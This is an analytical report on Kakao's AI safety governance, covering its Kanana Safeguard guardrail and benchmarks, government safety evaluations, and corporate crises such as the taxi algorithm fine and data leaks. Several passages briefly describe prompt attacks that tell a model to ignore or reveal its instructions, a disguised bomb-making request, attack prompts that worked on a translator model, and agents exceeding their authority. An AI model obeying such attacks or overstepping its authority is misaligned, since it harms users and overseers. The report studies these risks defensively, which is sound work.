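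Several of them have earlier ties to Kakao's work. Byeon helped write the user autonomy principle and may now have to advise on whether it is good enough. Kakao has advised on UNICEF's assessment method since 2022 and later used it for its youth checklist. The AI Safety Research Institute has an agreement with Kakao to jointly evaluate Kakao's AI services and technology. Kakao also sat on the committee that prepared the institute's founding.

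None of this suggests that the advisers are dishonest. Korea has few experts on AI ethics, and a company that has consulted them for years would struggle to find seven it didn't already know. Kim Myung-ju's position is still the most delicate, because Kakao relies on the joint evaluations to make its test results more credible. Those evaluations are less convincing if the head of the institute also helps shape the policies behind the products. Kim could reduce the problem by staying out of the institute's work on Kakao, or Kakao could publish Kim's advice.

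The completed checklists stay with the subcommittee. If the advisers could read a sample, they could see whether affiliates describe real problems or treat the checklist as a formality. They could also ask what happened to the services for which affiliates reported a risk.

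## What evidence is there that the system works?

Kakao has clearly built working safety tools, and outsiders have tested one of them. There is less evidence that its AI models are safe, and most of it comes from comparisons with other small models. The evidence is weakest for the reviews, because Kakao does not name a product that its reviewers changed, delayed or stopped in its public accounts of the process.

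### How Kanana Safeguard checks a conversation

Kakao's guardrail, Kanana Safeguard, is the best documented of the tools. Kakao released it on 27 May 2025 as three models, which anyone may download, modify and use commercially (Kakao, 2025).

| Model | What it reads | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | The user's message and the AI's answer | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
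| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | The user's message | Requests that call for an age check or professional advice, or that involve personal information or intellectual property |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | The user's message | Attempts to manipulate the AI, such as telling it to ignore its instructions or reveal hidden ones |

A service can run a message through these filters before passing it to its chatbot. If the message passes, the chatbot generates an answer, and the main Safeguard model checks the answer together with the message. The service then shows the answer or blocks it.

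Kakao's *AI’s self-protection system*, a chapter of the company's guide to its AI ethics work, explains why both the user's request and the chatbot's answer need to be checked. A user might ask for bomb-making instructions with the word "apple" in place of "bomb". A filter that checked only the answer might miss this, while one that checked the request could catch it. In other cases the danger depends on the answer, as when a student suggests secretly photographing a test paper and the chatbot can either help or refuse.

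Some questions are risky whatever the chatbot answers. Kakao's example is a user with an injured hand who asks whether they can use soju, a Korean spirit, as a disinfectant. Siren flags this as a request for professional advice, so the service can warn the user straight away.

Kakao cautions that a "safe" verdict means only that the text falls outside the listed categories, which don't include dependence on AI. Safeguard might not flag the imaginary companion chatbot for begging a lonely user to stay up talking until three in the morning. The main model also doesn't follow a conversation over several turns, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a hosting company's summary of the model's documentation, so it could miss a suicide plan that a user revealed through small hints over ten messages.

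AI agents need a different kind of check, because an agent that sounds polite and harmless can still spend money without permission. In October 2026, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads the AI Safety team, said that agents need a mechanism to detect when they exceed their authority at any step. ZDNet Korea reported that Kim promised to build one and apply it to services as soon as possible, so Kakao apparently did not yet have one in place.

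### Missed alarms and false alarms

A filter can miss unsafe messages or flag safe ones. Making it more sensitive usually reduces the misses but causes more false alarms.

In an invented example, users send 10,000 messages to a chatbot, and 100 of them are attacks. F1 is a common score that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect result. It equals twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms.

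| | Sensitive setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 70 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 30 |
| Safe messages wrongly flagged | 495 | 20 |
| F1 on these 10,000 messages | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| F1 on a test with 100 attacks and 100 safe messages | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The sensitive filter performs much better on the small test but much worse in real use, where safe messages vastly outnumber attacks. A high F1 on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often a filter will flag safe messages. F1 also can't determine which setting is better, because that depends on the service. Accepting 495 false alarms to avoid 25 extra misses might make sense for a service for teenagers in distress, but probably not for a shopping assistant.

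For the Prompt model, Kakao chose something like the relaxed setting. It judged that blocking normal messages was the greater risk at launch, and planned to catch more attacks through later updates. It reasoned that another Safeguard model checks the chatbot's answers anyway.

Relying on a second check is reasonable as long as it covers the same danger. But according to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Kanana Safeguard*, only the main model of the three checks answers. If an attack gets past the Prompt model and leads the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, the answer may not fit any of the main model's seven categories.

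### How well does the guardrail score?

Kakao's announcement said that Safeguard had a higher F1 than leading global models on Korean safety tasks, but gave no figures. The hosting company's summary says the main model scored 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test, ahead of Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* reports that Siren scored 0.926 on a separate internal test, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma.

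Kakao put some care into its tests, sorting the questions into four levels, from items that a model must pass because they match a written policy to long, complicated sentences and sentences with errors. Collecting Korean attacks for training and testing was difficult. When Kakao asked a language model to translate foreign attacks, some of them worked on the translator. Kakao switched to conventional machine translation, which sometimes changed the text so much that it was no longer an attack.

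The main weakness of these results is that Kakao wrote both the test and the definitions its models learned. A foreign model that distinguished rude from hateful content slightly differently would lose points even if its classifications were sensible.

Because Kakao released the models openly, competitors could run their own tests. K-intelligence's *Content Binary Guard* describes a rival guardrail from the telecoms company KT, and MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* describes another Korean competitor. Both compared F1 scores:

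| Test set | Kanana Safeguard | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | Tester's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's own set | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.984 |
| Kor Ethical QA, an open Korean set (KT) | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.978 |
| Harmful prompts in Korean translation (MarkrAI) | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.954 |
| Harmful answers in Korean translation (MarkrAI) | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.584 | 0.917 |
| Tricky but harmless Korean phrases (MarkrAI) | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.655 | 0.917 |

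Each developer's model ranked first on that developer's own test, so these rankings are not a sound basis for choosing a guardrail. Results for models the testers had no stake in are more useful. Kanana Safeguard beat Llama Guard 3 on four of the five sets, which partly supports Kakao's claim, but three of those leads were small, and it came last on Kor Ethical QA.

Its problem seems to be false alarms. On Kor Ethical QA, its miss rate and false alarm rate averaged 24.5%, so at least one was 24.5% or higher. If half of the answers were unsafe, the two published scores imply that it caught about 99% of the unsafe answers but also flagged 48% of the safe ones. If the share of unsafe answers was larger, the two error rates would be closer together.

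MarkrAI's results support the same conclusion. Korean has harmless expressions that sound alarming, such as "drug gimbap", which means rice rolls so tasty that they are addictive. On a test of needless blocking, MarkrAI's own model wrongly flagged 12.4% of safe prompts. The next best of the guardrails it compared flagged 31.4%, so Kanana Safeguard, which was also in the comparison, must have flagged at least that share. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because the test concentrates on confusing phrases. Still, Kakao promoted Kanana Safeguard for its grasp of Korean, and MarkrAI built its filter by training one of Kakao's own Kanana models.

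KT also tested Kanana Safeguard on chatbot answers that are displayed as they are being written. Checking every 100 characters, instead of waiting for the full answer, lowered its F1 from 0.935 to 0.904 on KT's set and from 0.802 to 0.739 on the open set. A service using Kanana Safeguard would have to accept more errors or make users wait for the full answer.

### Where is the guardrail in use?

Kakao said in November 2025 that it applied Kanana Safeguard across its major AI services, and repeated this in June 2026. Neither announcement lists the services, so it is unclear whether the guardrail checks conversations in "ChatGPT for Kakao", or which setting each service uses. Kakao has also been extending its guardrails to images and video, and the versions in its own products may be better than the ones competitors tested.

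The guardrail, Safeguard, may soon be tested outside Kakao. On 25 June 2026, Kakao signed an agreement with KT Cloud, KT's cloud computing company (Kakao, 2026). Under the agreement, Kakao will first put Safeguard on KT Cloud's platform, along with systems for evaluating models and for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The companies will then test the tools on customers' real uses and improve them. Finally, they plan to build a joint platform for managing safety tools.

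KT Cloud agreed to offer Safeguard even though KT has a competing product, which counts in Kakao's favour. But the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which is only a statement of plans. The second stage could produce much better evidence than the existing tests if the companies publish how many dangerous answers the tools caught and how many safe ones they blocked.

### What did the government's test find?

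The strongest outside evidence about Kakao's AI models is a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5 that the Ministry of Science and ICT published in December 2025. It was the ministry's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, and it used Korea's own evaluation tools. Kakao's model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), which gives no scores.

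*Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reports that the AI Safety Research Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which tests and certifies technology, carried out the evaluation with the ministry. None of the three is part of Kakao, so the result deserves more weight than the company's own tests. But both foreign models were older ones from 2024, and beating them doesn't show that Kanana was safe enough to release. The ministry also promotes Korean AI, so it had some reason to welcome a good result for a Korean model.

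Kakao ran a similar comparison itself in the summer of 2026, on its two small open Kanana-2 models. It used AssurAI, a test set of 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, which Kakao grouped into five areas: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. Another AI model graded the answers. The larger Kanana-2 model scored 0.70, against 0.66 for Google's Gemma and 0.62 for Alibaba's Qwen. The smaller one also scored 0.70, against 0.68 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen.

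Kim doesn't explain the scale in the article. If 0.70 means that 70% of the answers were acceptable, the models failed almost a third of a deliberately difficult test. The lead over Gemma is only 0.02, so a different AI grader might have reversed it.

Kakao helped write this test too. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han et al., 2025) lists three Kakao employees among its authors, including Kim Kyung-hoon, alongside researchers from TTA and the university KAIST. Kakao's staff had a say in which risks the test included, though this doesn't mean that Kakao trained its models on the questions. The test is public, so Google and Alibaba could have studied it as well. TTA helped finish the test set only a month before the government's evaluation, so it may have used AssurAI there too. If so, the two results are less independent than they look.

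Kakao released the Kanana-2 models on 28 July and published the scores on 18 August, so anyone who downloaded a model in the first three weeks had no results to consult. The tests may have come before the release, since Kim Kyung-hoon described the exercise as checking safety in advance. ZDNet Korea reported in October that Kakao's developers use the scores from the company's evaluation platform as a reference, but the article mentions no pass mark.

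### What such tests leave out

All of these comparisons rate models rather than the services people use. A model that gives good answers in a test can still do harm inside an app that remembers too much about its users or sends messages on their behalf. A service can also make a mediocre model safer by adding guardrails. Neither the government's evaluation nor Kakao's Kanana-2 test measured how safe KakaoTalk's users are when they talk to its AI.

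A content test may also miss rarer and more serious dangers. *AI Safety Assessment*, from the state-run Korea AI Safety Institute, gives the examples of models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight. These risks are probably small for Kanana-2, given its size, but they would matter more if Kakao built larger models or gave its agents more freedom.

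The institute could in principle fill some of these gaps, but it had evaluated only released models as of August 2026. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), it had tested 42 models by then, all of them, including the Korean ones, after launch. Its evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5 therefore can't have been a condition of release.

The institute has also kept most of its findings private. In January 2025 its director, Kim Myung-ju, said it would not disclose evaluation results because institutions used different criteria and tools (Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*). In June 2026 the institute promised to publish results gradually, ZDNet Korea reported.

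Kakao signed its agreement with the institute that September. According to 고 (2026), *카카오-AI안전연, AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축 MOU 체결*, the two will develop a system for evaluating AI safety and identifying risks. The joint evaluations would be far more persuasive if the institute published a Kakao result, including the failures, especially for a complete service.

### Has a review changed or stopped a product?

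Kakao says developers act on the AI Safety team's comments, which would mean that some services changed before launch. An example of such a change would be much better evidence, but ZDNet Korea's report on Kim Kyung-hoon's October talk doesn't include one.

The talk did include a concrete safeguard. In September 2026, Kakao began adding an invisible watermark to videos from Kanana Template, a feature that turns photos shared on KakaoTalk into AI videos. The watermark uses Google DeepMind's SynthID technology and can help identify a video as AI-made after someone shares it.

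The watermark shows that Kakao put a safety measure into a product, but not that it did so because of a risk review. Kakao had also issued internal transparency guidelines to match the AI Basic Act, and these guidelines stress telling users about AI in advance and labelling AI-generated content. The law may have been the main reason for the watermark, and Kakao might have added it without any review.

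The dispute over KakaoTalk's redesigned Friends tab in September 2025 is a clear example of correction after release. The public record doesn't show whether anyone in the risk process had warned against the redesign. Since the tab was not an AI model, the case is weak evidence about Kakao ASI. It does show that Kakao can quickly reverse an unpopular change once the public notices it, but the public may never notice a chatbot giving bad advice in private conversations.

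### The missing numbers

Asia Economy's *Kakao Releases Sustainability Report... 93% Governance Implementation Rate* mentions the launch of Kanana Safeguard but gives no count of AI safety reviews, refusals or incidents. Kakao gave precise figures on other subjects when it announced the 2025 sustainability report, including yearly greenhouse gas savings of 4,753 tonnes at its Ansan data centre and compliance with 14 of 15 corporate governance indicators.

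Kakao's *Bias Detection, Fairness Verification, and Transparency Assurance, AI Guardrails* describes sensible methods for detecting bias, such as changing one fact about a person to see whether the AI's decision changes. But it, too, doesn't name a model that staff tested this way or a bias that they found.

None of this shows that the reviews failed. Announcing that reviewers had stopped a product could reveal plans to competitors. Successful reviews are also hard to see from outside, because removing a dangerous feature early in development leaves no incident to report. A low number of incidents may mean that the products are safe or that nobody is looking for problems.

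The number of refusals alone wouldn't show whether the system works. Two companies could each review 100 services and refuse none, even if developers at the first changed 60 services at the reviewers' demand and reviewers at the second approved everything as it stood. A third company that refused ten might have stricter reviewers, or developers who propose worse products.

It would be more useful to know how many AI services Kakao launched in a year, how many had a full review, how many changed as a result, and how many later caused serious problems. The share that had a full review is especially important because Kim Kyung-hoon has acknowledged that putting every service through the process is difficult. Kakao could probably publish these figures without naming any product, since, according to ZDNet Korea, it already keeps records of whether its AI ethics measures are working.

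## Which crises did Kakao face before and during the reforms?

Kakao faced eight major crises between late 2021 and late 2024, and only one was mainly about how an algorithm treated people. Four were about executives' conduct, two about the handling of personal data, and one about a failure of backup systems. Courts rejected several of the accusations. They cleared Kakao's founder of share manipulation and cancelled the fine over the taxi algorithm, although the regulator has appealed the ruling on the fine.

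| Crisis | What failed, or allegedly failed | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao Pay share sale, December 2021 | Executive conduct | None | Ended with a resignation |
| Data centre fire and outage, October 2022 | Technical resilience | Government demands for fixes | Kakao accepted the main findings |
| Taxi dispatch algorithm, fine in February 2023 | Algorithm design (alleged) | 27.1 billion won | High Court cancelled the fine; Supreme Court appeal pending |
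| SM Entertainment share trading, February 2023 | Executive conduct (alleged) | None | Founder's acquittal is final |
| Open chat leak, March 2023 | Data handling | 15.1 billion won | Court upheld the fine; Kakao's appeal pending |
| Kakao Pay's transfers to Alipay, 2018 to 2024 | Data handling | 5.97 billion won, plus about 13 billion from financial regulators | Court upheld the smaller fine; Kakao Pay's appeal pending |
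| Taxi call blocking, fine in late 2024 | Executive conduct (alleged) | 15.1 billion won | Lawsuit and criminal trial under way |
| Kakao Mobility's accounts, ruling in November 2024 | Executive conduct (financial reporting) | About 3.5 billion won | Regulator found gross negligence |

### The Kakao Pay share sale

Kakao Pay listed its shares on 3 November 2021. On 10 December its chief executive, Ryu Young-joon, and seven other executives exercised their stock options, which let them buy shares at a low price fixed years earlier. They sold about 440,000 shares for roughly 90 billion won. Employees who had bought shares in the listing had to hold them for a year. Investors tend to take such a sale as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced.

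Ryu, whom Kakao had just chosen as its next co-chief executive, gave up that post in January 2022 after employees protested. The dispute was about fairness and timing, not a crime. The group then barred the chief executives of newly listed affiliates from selling their shares for two years.

### The data centre fire

On the afternoon of 15 October 2022, a fire broke out at SK C&C's data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, where Kakao kept many of its servers. KakaoTalk, the Daum portal, the Kakao T taxi app and Kakao Pay all failed. *Ministry of Science and ICT to Announce Measures Next Month* (Oh, 2022) reports that the nationwide outage lasted about ten hours. Some services took days to recover.

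Kakao published its own analysis on 7 December. It had put Lee Hwak-young, its chief technology officer in 2007 and by then the head of another company, in charge of the inquiry. Lee (2022), reporting for Asia Economy, gives the causes that the inquiry found:

- Kakao had backed up some systems only inside the Pangyo centre, so the fire took out the copies as well.
- Some of the tools that engineers needed for the recovery had no backup elsewhere.
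- Kakao had too few available staff and spare machines to replace a whole data centre. With KakaoTalk and the company's work messenger both down, staff also struggled to reach each other.
- Kakao had no control tower. Many parts of the group responded at the same time, but nobody had set up a company-wide team in advance to coordinate them.

The lack of backup tools was especially damaging. *Kakao Prevents Outages with Full System Multiplexing* (Choi and Cha, 2022) explains that Kakao had standby servers at another data centre but no duplicate of the tool for switching them on. The Ministry of Science and ICT also blamed insufficient redundancy. It told Kakao to spread KakaoTalk's messaging and login functions across more sites, hold disaster drills and prepare a compensation plan for users.

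Kakao promised to keep three copies of the management tool and to duplicate its monitoring system. It also set aside 460 billion won for the data centre it was building in Ansan. Compensation was harder to settle because Korea had no rules or precedents for the failure of a free service.

Lee Hwak-young found that Kakao had no control tower, meaning an emergency team that could coordinate engineers during an outage. None of the causes the inquiry listed concerned how Kakao approved new products.

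### What did the taxi algorithm favour?

Kakao Mobility's app let passengers request an ordinary taxi for free or pay a fee of up to 3,000 won to call a Kakao T Blue taxi, whose driver belonged to Kakao Mobility's franchise. Blue drivers could also take ordinary requests, so they competed with independent drivers. In February 2023 the Fair Trade Commission ruled that Kakao Mobility had secretly favoured its own drivers in this competition.

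In a note in the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024), the commission argued that the app gave Blue drivers priority for ordinary requests and spared them unprofitable trips of under a kilometre. Between May 2019 and July 2021, Blue drivers took 35 to 321 more trips a month than independent drivers and earned 1.04 to 2.21 times as much. This gap gave independent drivers a reason to join the franchise. Blue's share of Korea's franchise taxis rose from 14.2% in 2019 to 73.7% in 2021.

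Much of the dispute was about a change Kakao Mobility made in April 2020, which Lee describes in *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*. The app had mainly offered each request to the driver who could arrive soonest. After the change, it also considered the driver's acceptance rate (the share of offered trips the driver took) and gave priority to drivers above a threshold of 40% or 50%. Kakao Mobility described this as an AI recommendation.

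A rule about acceptance rates was almost certain to put independent drivers at a disadvantage, even though it looked neutral, because the two groups received their trips differently. The app assigned trips to Blue drivers automatically. Independent drivers saw the destination and had five seconds to decide, so they could turn down short or inconvenient trips, which was almost certain to lower their acceptance rates.

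In an invented example, an independent driver is three minutes away and accepts 30% of offers, while a Blue driver is six minutes away and accepts 95%. If 100 passengers make the same request and the app tries the independent driver first, 30 get a taxi in three minutes and the other 70 wait while the app looks for another driver. If the app tries the Blue driver first, 95 are matched immediately but wait six minutes for the taxi, and the independent driver gets only five offers.

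Kakao Mobility defended the change by arguing that drivers in Korea often refused trips they didn't like, so offering each trip to the nearest driver would have left passengers waiting longer for anyone to accept. It said the new method had raised the share of successful requests by 9 percentage points and cut the average wait for a driver to accept by 43%. The commission replied that taxis now came from farther away and took longer to arrive.

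Both claims could be true, because they cover different parts of the same wait. Passengers care about the total wait, and Lee gives no figure for it from either side.

The commission also had evidence about intent. Before the change, Kakao Mobility had estimated that about 73% of trips would go to Blue drivers. Employees had written in a work chat that the commission would catch them if the priority for franchise drivers became known. The company had not told drivers about the new rule. These facts show that Kakao Mobility knew whom the change would help, but it could still have made the change mainly to find taxis faster.

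The commission first announced a fine of 25.7 billion won, about twice Kakao Mobility's operating profit for 2021, and later set it at 27.1 billion. It also ordered the company to remove the discriminatory parts of the algorithm.

### Why did the High Court cancel the fine?

On 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and all the commission's orders (*Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*, The Asia Business Daily). In *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, a guide for lawyers, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) write that the court appears to have accepted Kakao Mobility's explanation and found no intent to favour Blue drivers. According to the company, the algorithm looked for drivers who were likely to accept, and Blue drivers accepted more often because they didn't know the destination.

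The law firm Kim & Chang, which represented Kakao Mobility, explains more of the court's reasoning in a sponsored article, IFLR's *South Korea*. According to the firm, the court held that the two groups of drivers worked under such different terms that it could not compare them for discrimination. It also found that the commission had not specified what independent drivers lost, and that its figures on their income reflected factors unrelated to the algorithm. The firm represented the winning side and is not a neutral source, but its account fits the one by Jeon and colleagues. Kim So-young, a former judge, was also working at Kim & Chang when Kakao appointed her to chair the Compliance and Trust Committee.

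The commission appealed to the Supreme Court in June 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026, according to eToday's *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서* (2026). For now, no finding of discrimination stands against Kakao Mobility, but a lawyer at another large company told the newspaper that the case had already badly damaged its reputation, whatever the final ruling.

This is the crisis closest to AI risk, because nothing had malfunctioned. The algorithm picked drivers who were likely to accept, as its designers intended, so a test of its accuracy would have found no fault. A bias review could easily have found the gap between the two groups, since Kakao Mobility had estimated it in advance. The reviewers would then have had to decide whether the gap was unfair. The commission thought the drivers' different terms made the rule discriminatory, while the court treated those terms as a reason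 not to compare the two groups.

### The fight for SM Entertainment

In February 2023 Kakao was competing with the K-pop company Hybe for SM Entertainment. Hybe had offered SM's shareholders 120,000 won a share. Such an offer usually fails if the market price rises above it, because shareholders can get more on the stock market. On 28 February, the last day of Hybe's offer, Kakao and Kakao Entertainment bought 4.9% of SM on the market.

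Prosecutors argued Kakao placed its orders to keep the share price above Hybe's offer, which would have been criminal manipulation. Kakao's lawyers said buying shares on the market was normal in a contest for control.

Authorities arrested Bae Jae-hyun, Kakao's investment chief, on 19 October 2023 and questioned Kim Beom-su, the founder, for 16 hours a few days later. The Asia Business Daily's *Following Samsung, Kakao Also Chooses 'Compliance Oversight Committee'* links these events to Kakao's announcement on 3 November of its compliance committee. Investigators detained Kim in July 2024, prosecutors charged him on 8 August, and a court granted him bail that October.

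Prosecutors sought 15 years in prison and a 500 million won fine for Kim, according to Reuters' *South Korean court clears Kakao founder of stock manipulation charges* (2025). The Seoul Southern District Court acquitted him on 21 October 2025, ruling that large purchases could move a share price without amounting to manipulation.

The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judges had not properly examined recorded phone calls and witness statements. They again asked for 15 years in prison for Kim, 12 for Bae and seven for Hong Eun-taek, Kakao's former chief executive (정, 2026, *항소심서도 '징역 15년 구형' 김범수 "불법 지시한 적 없어" 호소⋯11월 20일 선고*). They also asked for fines of 500 million won each for Kakao and Kakao Entertainment. Kim told the court that he had never ordered anything illegal and had urged his colleagues to negotiate peacefully with Hybe.

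On 20 November 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld Kim's acquittal. *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court also ruled in favour of Bae, Hong and other executives. The judges said that a company may build up a friendly stake during a takeover contest by buying shares on the market in the usual way. They reasoned that every trade can affect a price, so punishing purchases for that reason alone would extend criminal liability without limit. They also found that the pattern of Kakao's orders showed none of the usual signs of manipulation, such as orders designed to fix the closing price.

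Kim's acquittal became final on 27 November, when prosecutors let the deadline for a further appeal pass (The Korea Times, *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal*, 2026). The investigation and trial had lasted more than three years.

The case over buying shares in a music company had also put KakaoBank at risk, although the bank had no part in the purchase. 정 (2026) explains in *'2심 무죄' 사법 리스크 덜어낸 카카오⋯김범수 "새로운 도전 힘 보탤 것* that Korean law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its executives do at work, and that a conviction of Kakao could have raised doubts about whether it was fit to remain a major shareholder of the bank.

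### The open chat leak

KakaoTalk's open chat lets people join rooms with strangers without giving out their phone numbers. In March 2023 Korean media reported that people were selling the personal data of open chat users. The database on sale linked phone numbers and profile names to the rooms users had joined. It could identify someone who had used a nickname to join a room about debt or illness.

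The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, found that about 65,000 records had leaked. In May 2024 it fined Kakao 15.1 billion won, which Yonhap called the regulator's highest penalty yet against a Korean company. Kakao objected that the member numbers and temporary IDs in the leak contained no personal information.

The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the fine on 15 January 2026. Kakao had begun encrypting open chat in August 2020, but only for new rooms. The judges reasoned that Kakao therefore knew or should have known about the danger, and had done nothing further about it. They also ruled that Kakao broke the law by failing to tell the authorities and its users about the leak, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'*.

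Kakao appealed within a week. At the first hearing, on 3 September 2026, it argued that nothing had leaked from its systems because hackers had created the identifying information elsewhere by combining separate identifiers. The regulator answered that the technical route doesn't matter once a third party has the information. *Kakao takes 'no leak' argument to South Korea's high court* (Lee, 2026) reports both positions. Even if Kakao wins on the legal meaning of "leak", the case shows that checking identifiers one at a time is a weakness, because data that looks harmless alone can identify a person when combined.

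### Kakao Pay's transfers to Alipay

Kakao Pay's case also began with data, which the company supplied for a predictive model built by the Chinese payment company Alipay. The model gave each person an "NSF score", short for "non-sufficient funds", because Apple wanted to know whether customers were likely to have enough money for their App Store purchases.

PIPC (2025) describes two sets of transfers. Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay three batches of data on about 16 million users to help build the model. It then sent data every day from 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, covering about 40 million people in total. The data used to build the model included coded phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of recent payments and transfers.

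Kakao Pay included Android users in the transfers, although Apple had no use for their scores. Less than 20% of the people whose data went abroad were Apple users, so most had no connection to the purpose of the transfer. The daily transfers continued for five months after Kakao Pay signed its agreement with the Compliance and Trust Committee.

In January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won for sending the data without proper consent. It also ordered Alipay to destroy the model, which goes further than a fine because it takes away what Alipay gained from the data.

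Kakao Pay argued that Alipay was its contractor and that it had protected the data by hashing it, or replacing each detail with a code. Hashing hides a phone number, but the same number normally produces the same code, so a company can still link one person's records over several years.

The Seoul Administrative Court sided with the regulator on 11 June 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the court held that users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data for identification and billing, but had not clearly consented to scoring. The judges also saw Alipay as working for Apple rather than for Kakao Pay, which undermined the argument that Alipay was Kakao Pay's contractor.

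Kakao Pay has appealed the ruling. *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* (Kang, 2026) reports that financial regulators have separately notified the company of a fine of about 13 billion won over the same transfers, and that police are investigating. Some in the industry say that three sets of proceedings over one matter are excessive, and worry that the ruling could discourage companies from using outside specialists to build fraud detection systems and AI models.

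### Call blocking and Kakao Mobility's accounts

Kakao Mobility faced two more cases in late 2024. In the first, the Fair Trade Commission found that the company had asked four rival taxi franchises to share confidential business information in real time. When rivals refused, Kakao Mobility blocked their drivers from receiving ordinary requests through its app. The app had more than 90% of the taxi-hailing market, so it was very hard for drivers to do without.

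The software blocked rivals, but the commission objected to the business decision to cut them off, so the case is more about executive conduct than algorithm design.

The fine depended partly on a dispute about Kakao Mobility's accounts. The company collected about 20% of each franchise taxi's fares as a fee and paid most of that back under separate contracts for data and advertising. On a fare of 10,000 won, for example, it might collect 2,000 won and return 1,600. Kakao Mobility used the gross method, which counts the whole 2,000 won as revenue. The net method would have counted only the 400 won the company kept.

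In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission, which rules on accounting violations, decided that Kakao Mobility should have used the net method. It found gross negligence rather than deliberate fraud, a less serious finding than the company had faced during the investigation. The commission fined the company about 3.5 billion won.

The accounting change reduced Kakao Mobility's fine in the call-blocking case, because the Fair Trade Commission bases such fines on revenue. The commission cut the penalty from the 72.4 billion won it had announced to 15.1 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse Kakao Mobility Fine Reduced*.

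Kakao Mobility is challenging that fine in the Seoul High Court. The company and some of its executives are also on trial over the blocking. In June 2026 they argued that the law cannot force even a monopolist to share the source of its competitiveness, Edaily reported.

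## Was central oversight a response to the crises?

The crises explain some of Kakao's new bodies much better than others. The investigation into Kakao's purchase of SM Entertainment shares led to the Compliance and Trust Committee and was a major reason for rebuilding the CA Council. The 2022 outage probably sped up the creation of the ERM Committee, but Kakao had already begun to formalise its risk management. The AI Safety team and Kakao ASI seem to have come mainly from Kakao's plans for AI products. But Kakao ASI relies on the ERM Committee, so the crises still affected how Kakao handles AI risk.

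### The crises and the new bodies in order

| Date | Crisis or outside event | Kakao's new rule or body |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | | Algorithm ethics charter |
| December 2021 | Kakao Pay executives sell their shares | |
| Early 2022 | | Community Alignment Center, a new group control tower |
| 29 March 2022 | | Risk management regulation and a company-wide risk officer |
| 25 July 2022 | | Community Technology Ethics Committee |
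| 15 October 2022 | Data centre fire and outage | |
| December 2022 | | ERM Committee (Kakao also gives 2023) |
| February 2023 | Taxi algorithm fine; SM share purchases | |
| March 2023 | News of the open chat leak | Group guidelines for responsible AI |
| October 2023 | Arrest of Kakao's investment chief | |
| November 2023 | | Compliance and Trust Committee; temporary management reform committee |
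| January 2024 | | Rebuilt CA Council |
| April 2024 | | AI Safety team; Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee |
| May 2024 | Open chat fine; end of the Alipay transfers; AI Seoul Summit | |
| June 2024 | NAVER's safety framework | |
| July 2024 | Detention of Kakao's founder | |
| October 2024 | Kakao unveils its Kanana service | Kakao ASI |
| Late 2024 | Call-blocking fine; ruling on Kakao Mobility's accounts | |
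| December 2024 | National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | |

From December 2021 to the end of 2024, Kakao never went more than about ten months without a new crisis or a major development in an old one. A body created at almost any point in that period would therefore look like a response to a crisis.

Kakao's technical repairs after the outage addressed particular failures. According to *2022 카카오의 약속과 책임*, its ESG report for 2022, Kakao put its infrastructure engineers directly under the chief executive. It planned to spend more than three times as much on infrastructure over the next five years as it had over the previous five. It also wanted its services to still have a backup after losing one of three data centres. Kakao (2024) reports that it held a company-wide recovery drill in September 2023. The oversight bodies are less clearly linked to the crises than these repairs are, so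 assessing that link requires looking at what Kakao said about each body and what powers it gave them.

### Did the outage create the ERM Committee?

Kakao's board approved the risk management regulation and appointed the risk officer on 29 March 2022, according to Kakao's *Difference between Charter and Code*. That was more than six months before the fire, so the outage can't have been the cause. The Kakao Pay share sale is a more plausible trigger, because it had happened less than four months earlier and had already led the group to restrict executives' share sales. But Kakao doesn't give the sale as a reason for the regulation.

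Kakao's ESG report for 2022 contradicts itself on when the ERM Committee began. Two chapters say "during 2022", while the opening letter by Choi Se-jung, who chairs the board's ESG Committee, says 2023. A chapter on user protection mentions a risk management committee "newly established in February 2022". The February date is probably a mistake. The board did not approve the regulation until the end of March, when it also appointed a single risk officer, and Kakao says the committee replaced the system that relied on that officer.

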